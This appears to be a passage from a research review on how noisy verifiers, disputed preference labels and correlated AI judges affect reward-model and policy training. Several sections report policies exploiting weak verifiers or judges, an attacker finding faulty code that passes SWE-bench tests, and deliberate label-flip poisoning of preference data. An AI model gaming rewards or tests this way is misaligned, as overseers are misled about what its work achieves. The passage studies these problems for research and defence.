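A preference-trained reward model ranks responses without accepting or rejecting them, so it has no false-positive rate until someone chooses a threshold. Suppose it scores the correct response to an easy question 5 and the wrong one 3, and the correct response to a hard question 1 and the wrong one −1. It ranks both pairs correctly, so its accuracy is 100%. With a threshold of 4, it accepts one of the two correct responses and neither wrong one, so J is 0.5. With a threshold of 2, it accepts both responses to the easy question and neither response to the hard one, so J is 0.

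GRPO wouldn't have this problem, because it compares responses to the same question. But it also uses the size of the score differences, which neither pairwise accuracy nor J measures.

The conversion is exact in one special case. If a verifier outputs only 0 or 1, every pair contains one correct and one wrong response, and a coin toss settles ties, then

pairwise accuracy = (1 + J) / 2,

provided that the verifier's decisions on the two responses are independent. An accuracy of 75% then corresponds to a flip rate of 25%. The 75% reward model that Lv and colleagues used doesn't meet these conditions. It gave continuous scores to open-ended answers, and the less helpful answer in a pair was not necessarily wrong.

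### A matched test

A direct comparison of the two kinds of reward would keep the error rates the same and change only how the errors arise. It needs a task that a trusted program can mark, such as coding with thorough unit tests:

1. Train a policy on a learned verifier's decisions to accept or reject each response.
2. Run the unit tests on the same responses and record the learned verifier's FPR and FNR throughout training.
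3. Train a second policy on the unit-test results, with random errors injected at the recorded rates.
4. Train a third policy on the clean results, and score all three with unit tests on new problems.

For example, if 400 of 1,000 responses are correct and the learned verifier rejects 40 of them and accepts 120 of the 600 wrong ones, its FNR is 10% and its FPR is 20%. In the second run, the experimenter would then reject each correct response with probability 0.1 and accept each wrong one with probability 0.2.

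The experimenter also has to decide whether to change the injected error rates during training. If the first policy learns to exploit the verifier, the recorded false positive rate may rise towards 1, and copying it would make the second policy fail as well. Both options would be useful, because keeping the initial rates tests whether a measurement before training predicts the outcome, while updating them at every step tests whether the pattern of errors matters beyond their rate.

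Real errors also cluster by problem. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between a rule's failures on eight responses to the same prompt, although shared difficulty may explain part of this correlation. A further run could inject errors with the same clustering, since clustering alone changes the result.

If the learned verifier and the matched random errors led to equally good policies, flip experiments would be a reasonable guide to that verifier. If the learned verifier led to a worse policy, that would point to exploitation or another systematic error. It could also lead to a better policy if the policy learned to avoid the false negatives.

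Plesner and colleagues came close to this design. They measured the error rates of two language-model verifiers on responses from the policies they trained, but did not inject random errors at those rates. Cai and colleagues trained on a judge's rewards and, separately, on rewards with injected errors. The injected errors had an FPR of 0.1 and an FNR of 0.2, which were not matched to the judge's rates. Neither group has run the matched test, which is an inference from these experiments.

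### Do reward-model benchmarks predict training results?

Training a policy on every candidate reward model is expensive, so developers usually compare reward models on a fixed set of responses. The resulting ranking may not match how well policies perform after training with those reward models. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations to test whether it does.

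*A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, by Frick, Li and colleagues, describes a benchmark with 16,038 pairs of responses that people compared on the Chatbot Arena website. It also contains 2,555 prompts with 32 responses each, which a program can mark as correct or wrong. Researchers can therefore check whether the response a reward model ranks highest among them is correct, which a test on single pairs cannot show.

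Frick and colleagues calculated 12 metrics of reward models in 12 domains. They then trained language models with different reward models, had people vote on the results, and looked for the metrics that best predicted those votes. A developer can use those metrics without repeating the training, as long as they are also predictive for the developer's own algorithm and starting model.

*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) makes a similar comparison for reward models that should reflect an individual user's preferences. It reports that its benchmark correlates significantly better than others with the results of best-of-n sampling and PPO. It also criticises earlier studies for judging trained policies by indirect measures, such as accuracy on unrelated question sets. The higher correlation may partly reflect how closely the benchmark matches the task, so the result doesn't show that one benchmark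 predicts training results best in general.

Other results show that a reward's performance on fixed tests can be a poor guide to how well it works in training. Gupta and Joshi report that xVerify was far more accurate than the rule-based Math-Verify at classifying answers but improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points. A judge that worked through a checklist was less accurate on RewardBench than specialised reward models, yet policies trained with it were better. A reward model that scored individual reasoning steps resisted attacks in a fixed test, but a policy learned to exploit it during training.

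Benchmark accuracy is useful for discarding poor reward models but much less useful for choosing between good ones, partly because optimisation favours responses with rare, extreme scores, while a benchmark mostly measures typical ones. Suppose one response in 1,000 is wrong but scores higher than any correct response. A random pair will almost never contain such a response, but best-of-1,000 sampling will select one 63% of the time.

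### Gupta and Joshi's reporting protocol

Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies published up to September 2026. They compare the direction of effects and not their size, because the studies differ too much in models, training budgets and standards of correctness. To make future results more comparable, they recommend reporting the following:

| Topic | What to report |
|---|---|
| Verifier | Its name, version and settings for extracting answers; what it judges at a time; separately, the grader used for the final evaluation |
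| Verifier errors | FPR and FNR, or J with an interval, on the policy's own responses at the start and end of training; the pattern of the errors; attempts to fool learned verifiers; the share of invalid responses |
| Training | A trusted reward beside the training reward; the final and best checkpoints; pass@1 and pass@k; the variation between runs |
| Evaluation | More than one model family; random and format-only rewards for comparison; tests newer than the model and a check for contamination; results by problem and category |
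| Rewards without reference answers | The accuracy of the rewards, not only of the labels |
| Data | Audited reference answers; training examples from other models filtered by true reward; published code and verdicts |

They also advise against treating the variety of a policy's responses as a sign of healthy training. In Chen and colleagues' experiments with random rewards, policies with less varied responses were not reliably more accurate.

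The verifier's settings can greatly affect which correct answers it accepts. Four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same correct answers written in different notation, and two configurations of the same library gave different results for 49.9% of them. Answer extraction alone can shift scores on the MATH problems by up to 10 points, so the final grader could account for part of an apparent loss from noise.

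Requiring developers to measure FPR and FNR on the policy's own responses would prevent the confusion over the MATH-500 figures, but it would take a lot of trusted checking. With 250 correct and 250 wrong responses, an FPR of 0.1 and an FNR of 0.3, the 95% interval for J is about 0.53 to 0.67. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many checked responses, and the developer has to repeat the checking at the end of training.

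## What simulated noise leaves out of real feedback

Experiments that flip preference labels at random assume that each comparison has one correct label, every label is equally likely to be wrong, and errors are independent. Real feedback often violates these assumptions, so 25% disagreement among annotators can affect training differently from a 25% flip rate.

### How often annotators agree

Wang and colleagues cite two early figures for agreement on preference labels. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowd workers on about 63% of comparisons, and OpenAI's labellers agreed with one another on 72.6%. To convert such a figure into a flip rate, suppose that every comparison has a right answer and that two annotators each miss it independently with probability f. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

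agreement = (1 − f)² + f².

Agreement of 72.6% then implies a flip rate of 16%, and 63% implies 25%, the rate Coste and colleagues chose to imitate human disagreement. These flip rates depend on the assumptions behind the conversion. If Anthropic's researchers were always right, for example, 63% agreement would mean that the crowd workers' error rate was 37%.

More recent data sets also show limited agreement. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained the individual annotations behind two of them, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones and equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. They also counted pairs on which annotators preferred different responses, excluding those where everyone recorded a tie or only a slight preference.

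| | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | about 10,000 | about 12,000 |
| Annotators per pair | 4 | 3 to 5 |
| Weighted kappa | 0.268 | 0.389 |
| Pairs with diverging preferences | 39% | 24% |

The standard release of HelpSteer2 excludes the pairs annotators disagreed on most, so developers who download it see less disagreement than the annotators had.

These counts do not show why people disagreed. Four annotators who all wanted the same thing but each made random errors 12% of the time would still disagree on about 39% of pairs.

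### Disagreement without error

Zhang and colleagues therefore read samples of the disputed pairs and recorded possible reasons for each dispute. A pair could have several.

| Possible reason | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
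| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

The last row comes closest to labelling error, because an annotator may have overlooked a false statement. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences. This is plausible, but a careless click on a pair of responses of different lengths would also look like a disagreement about length. The researchers agreed only moderately when coding the reasons for disagreement, with a kappa of just under 0.6.

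Some pairs have no single true label to flip. One MultiPref prompt asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One response rejects the idea, and the other offers methods. Two attentive annotators can understand both responses and still choose differently because their views differ on animals or on what an assistant should refuse.

Error and difference of opinion can produce the same agreement rate. Annotators would agree 72.6% of the time if each erred at random on about 16% of comparisons, or if they were unanimous on about 45% of pairs and evenly split on the rest. Collecting more labels for each pair would reveal the right answer if the disagreement came from random error, but it would only confirm an even split, where none of the labels is wrong.

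The usual training methods treat response pairs that annotators dispute the same way as pairs they agree on. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on HelpSteer2 to predict annotators' combined ratings on a five-point scale. Its scores for the two responses differed by an average of 1.57 points when annotators agreed, and by 1.34 points when each response had annotators who strongly preferred it. A policy trained on these scores would be rewarded almost as much for taking a side in a dispute as for giving an answer that everyone prefers. Zhang and colleagues also trained models that predict a range of rewards for each response, and these were better at recognising disputed pairs.

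Label-flip experiments cannot detect the harm from ignoring disagreement among users, because their gold reward has only one ranking. Suppose 60% of users want short answers and 40% want detailed ones. If the gold reward matches the majority's preference, a policy that always answers briefly gets a perfect score, even though it gives 40% of users the answer they like less.

### Two audits of HH-RLHF

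In *Elephant in the Room*, Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024) audited the labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's widely used dialogue data set, by asking GPT-4 four times which response in each pair was better. They accepted a verdict if at least three of the four answers agreed. Of 76,256 training pairs, GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 51,714, disagreed with it on 20,938 (27%), and split evenly on 2,368. Liu and colleagues removed the evenly split pairs, along with 1,236 pairs that had toxic preferred responses, identical responses or an empty response.

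The 27% measures how often GPT-4 disagreed with the human label, and the human label may be the better one in many of these pairs. Where GPT-4 gave a verdict, it agreed with the original label 71% of the time, more often than Anthropic's researchers had agreed with the crowd workers. A second human annotator might well have reversed as many labels. The published prompt also always lists the originally preferred response first, so the count would be distorted if GPT-4 tends to favour one position.

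For both models that Liu and colleagues tried, training with DPO on the cleaned data produced higher-scoring policies than training on the original data. But the scores came from Starling-34B, a reward model from a project that trains on AI feedback, so it may share some of GPT-4's preferences.

Wang and colleagues audited the same data set in a different way, by training ten reward models on it and averaging their score gaps between the preferred and rejected response in each pair. For about 25% of the training pairs the average was negative, meaning the models on average scored the rejected response higher even though they had trained on that label. On a validation set, the 500 labels with the lowest averages matched GPT-4's choice only 16.4% of the time, compared with 95.6% for the 500 with the highest.

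The two audits flag similar shares of the data, but neither can detect a bias present in most of the labels. If most labels favour long answers, ten reward models trained on them will all learn the same preference and flag the labels of the few annotators who did not share it.

### Errors gather on hard and ambiguous cases

A uniform flip rate puts as many errors on obvious comparisons as on difficult ones. On HH-RLHF pairs that the ten reward models scored almost equally, GPT-4 matched the human label 54.4% of the time, barely better than chance. In Liu and colleagues' counts, where GPT-4 gave a verdict, it disagreed with 24% of the human labels in the basic helpfulness test set but 45% in the "online" test set, which Anthropic collected with models already trained on human feedback. Better models write pairs of responses that are harder to tell apart, which may explain the difference.

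Some simulations do reverse close pairs most often, including the stochastic teacher in B-Pref and two of the three noise sources used by Gao, Alon and Metzler. But real labels also appear to be wrong for some pairs that are not close. Wang and colleagues give an example in which the recorded winner scored 5.86 points below the loser on average. If that were the true gap, Bradley-Terry noise would produce such a label about three times in 1,000.

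Verifiers have the same weakness on hard mathematics problems. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a verifier without reference answers wrongly rejected 49.0% of correct responses in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest. The average error rate understates the effect on training, because once a policy solves the easy problems every time, they stop contributing to GRPO's updates. The remaining updates come from the problems on which the verifier is least reliable.

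### Biases that annotators share

Majority voting removes independent errors but strengthens a shared preference. Suppose two responses are equally good and each annotator picks the longer one with probability 0.6. A majority of nine annotators picks it 73% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time, so adding annotators makes the data look cleaner while increasing the bias. The same happens if annotators lean slightly towards responses that agree with the user.

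Zhang and colleagues note earlier evidence that preference labels favour long responses overall, but they found that individuals often disagree about length. Both can be true, since many people can prefer shorter responses even when the majority prefers longer ones. An experiment that flips labels at random simulates only the disagreement between individuals, not the overall preference for length, because random flips favour no particular kind of response.

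AI judges share tendencies too. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that all nine language models in a panel favoured whichever response came first, even though the prompt warned them against it and the researchers randomised the order.

### Nine judges with about two votes

Kohli mainly asked how much a panel of judges adds to a single judge. The judges were nine models from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, they first decided whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. Each pair already had labels from 100 people, and the most common human label served as the correct answer.

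For each judge, Kohli recorded which items it got wrong and then calculated the correlation between every two judges' errors. With k judges and an average correlation of φ, the number of independent judges that would carry the same information is

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ).

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges amounted to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would amount to fewer than 2.6.

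All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, though fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Ambiguous sentences explain only part of this, because the effective number of independent votes rose only to 2.67 on items where at least 80% of people had agreed. Changing the wording or the sampling temperature made almost no difference, and asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Choosing judges from different companies did not solve the problem either, since the judges in each of the three most similar pairs came from different companies.

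The result closest to RLHF comes from 1,000 preference pairs in RewardBench, where the nine judges had 1.99 effective votes and their majority was right 92.7% of the time. In Kohli's simulation of independent judges with the same individual error rates, the majority was right 99.5% of the time. A developer who assumed independence would expect about one wrong label in 200 and get about one in 14. The best single judge was more accurate than the panel, at 95.5%, but identifying it requires labels already known to be correct.

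Human panels seem more independent, with an estimated 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes from ten annotators. That estimate overstates their independence, because Kohli scored the annotators against their own majority, so any mistake that most of them shared counted as the correct answer.

Statistical methods for combining votes can account for correlation. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* warns that ignoring it can produce labels that are confidently wrong. *From Many Voices to One* tries to separate a response's quality from influences on several judges at once, such as response length. Gupta and Joshi report that this method beat majority voting on most benchmarks. The established methods that Kohli tested closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, except for an unstable one that helped on one data set and hurt on another. Neither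 study used the combined labels to train a policy.

### Errors that persist and rates that change

A mistake in a stored label, such as a faulty database query in BIRD, recurs on every pass over the data, unlike a simulated flip that is redrawn each time. Asking an AI judge again does not necessarily help. If GPT-4 had disagreed with each HH-RLHF label independently 28% of the time, its four answers per pair would have split evenly on about 24% of the pairs. They split evenly on only 3%, so GPT-4 mostly repeated its answer, whether it was right or wrong.

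The error rate can also change while the policy trains, even if the judge stays the same. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a language model graded medical answers against a list of criteria. With a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers did not meet grew from 39% to 65% during training. There was no such trend with a strong judge. The policy may be learning to exploit the weak judge, or it may be writing answers that are harder to grade. Simulating noise with a flip rate fixed in advance leaves out both possibilities.

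A better judge cannot correct a poor list of criteria. In the same work, even when the model was trained with the strong judge, judges who compared the answers without the list preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4% of prompts. The fault is in the developer's criteria, and a flip rate cannot describe it.

### Noise that depends on what is being compared

*Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) tests whether a method built for random label flips also copes with structured ones. Like B-Pref, it uses simulated robots, and it corrupts between 10% and 40% of the labels. Under "distance" noise, errors are more likely when two clips of movement look alike. "Margin" noise flips the labels of pairs that the current reward model separates least clearly, so the set of flipped labels changes as the model learns. A hybrid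 combines the two.

RIME, the method used to train the robots, looks for wrong labels by comparing each label with the reward model's prediction. It keeps labels that fit the prediction and reverses those that strongly contradict it. If the model gives one clip a 95% chance of being preferred, a label for the other clip has a loss of 3.0 and stands out. Margin noise places its errors on closer pairs. If the model gives one clip a 55% chance, the wrong label has a loss of 0.80 and the right one 0.60, so the two are hard to distinguish.

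The table shows the average final reward over five runs for two of the three robots.

| Noise | Walker, 10% | Walker, 40% | HalfCheetah, 10% | HalfCheetah, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform flips | 848 | 120 | 652 | 309 |
| Distance | 777 | 360 | 585 | 270 |
| Margin | 918 | 113 | 550 | 2 |
| Distance and margin | 762 | 170 | 562 | 0 |

On HalfCheetah, the robot kept some ability to run with 40% uniform flips but almost none with 40% margin flips. On Walker, distance noise did less harm than uniform flips at 40%, probably because confusing two similar clips matters little. Many of the smaller differences are within the spread between runs.

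Li and colleagues also compared RIME with three methods that do not try to find wrong labels. RIME came first in 6% of the settings on HalfCheetah, 37% on Walker and 44% on a four-legged robot. The researchers take this as evidence that explicit denoising may not carry over to structured noise. The HalfCheetah result supports them, but on the other two robots RIME came first more often than the 25% expected if all four methods were equally good.

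In a further test, models that can interpret images labelled the clips. The smallest, with 7 billion parameters, chose wrongly 45.8% of the time when judging how well a cart balanced a pole. The policy trained on its labels still learned a good deal, reaching a final reward of −201, compared with −2,237 for uniform flips at the same rate. Most of the model's mistakes were on nearly identical images. With two larger and more accurate models, uniform flips did less harm than the models' own errors, although those comparisons rest on single runs. Simulating real feedback with uniform flips at the same error rate can therefore make the feedback look worse or better than it is.

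Gao, Alon and Metzler found that random flips and flips concentrated on close pairs harmed language models about equally. But they trained their policies without a denoising step, which structured errors could have misled, and their noise did not depend on the model's uncertainty. Wang and colleagues, who also worked with language, report that conventional methods for noisy labels were poorly suited to preference data because they ignore differences between examples. Methods that estimate an error rate for each example account for these differences, but researchers have so far tested them mainly on simulated noise.

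### Deliberate corruption

Someone who contributes preference data may mislabel it on purpose. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, distinguish this from the mistakes of tired or poorly informed annotators, and note that existing robust methods mainly address random noise or changes in the data. Results from random flips offer little reassurance against deliberate mislabeling, because an attacker can choose labels that all push training in the same direction, whereas random errors partly cancel.

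The defence removes or gives less weight to the comparisons that would change training most if reversed, without trying to identify which labels are false. This limits the damage from a given number of false labels, but it discards some of the most informative honest ones, and the developer has to guess an upper limit on how many labels are false. The guarantees cover a simplified class of policies, and outside that class the defence has had only preliminary tests on small neural networks.

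### What simulation makes possible

A drawback of real feedback is that nobody knows which labels are wrong. The HH-RLHF audits could only compare one fallible opinion with another. Kohli could measure the judges' errors because 100 people had labelled every sentence pair, but few preference data sets have nearly as many labels per comparison.

In a simulated task, researchers can check feedback against a known correct answer. In *Navigating Noisy Feedback*, Lin, Shi and colleagues (2024) had language models rank situations in a small grid world, where an agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. A program could determine which situation was closer to the goal, so the researchers could check every ranking and the scoring model they trained on each set of rankings.

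| Source of the rankings | Rankings correct | Scoring model correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 54% | 55% |
| Mixtral | 65% | 74% |
| Llama-3 70B | 89% | 97% |
| GPT-4 | 98% | 98% |

With Mixtral and the larger Llama, the scoring model was more accurate than the labels it had learned from, which suggests that many of the errors cancelled out. When the rankings were close to chance, they contained almost no signal to recover. Nobody could have told these cases apart without the known answers.

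Simulation also lets an experimenter change the error rate by an exact amount, which isn't possible with human annotators, while keeping the prompts, the model and the training budget the same. Other researchers can then repeat the run with the same flipped labels. Simulated errors don't have to be uniform. Li and colleagues simulated structured noise, and Egashira and colleagues built verifiers with exploitable faults. Such experiments keep the advantages of a known ground truth, but researchers have to find out how real errors are structured before they can simulate them.

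### Small models and familiar tasks

The policies in these experiments are also unlike the largest models in use. Gupta and Joshi counted 46 training studies with verifiable rewards, of which 44 used Qwen, and few of the policies had more than 32 billion parameters. Policies in the preference experiments had at most about 8 billion. The main exception is Zhu and Kang's work on database queries, where annotation errors also damaged much larger models.

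It is hard to predict how the other results would change with scale. A stronger policy starts with more correct answers, which should help it learn despite random errors. But it may also find verifier faults that a weaker policy would not, as Huang and colleagues suspect. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, larger size did not protect reward models from the effects of training on flipped labels.

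The tasks studied are also narrow. Gupta and Joshi found no study that examined verifier errors while training agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools. The only evidence for agents comes from audits. In one audit, an automated attacker searched for faulty code changes that would pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems, and succeeded on 28.5% of the sampled tasks. The attacker searched for these changes deliberately, so the figure does not measure how often a policy would come across them during training.
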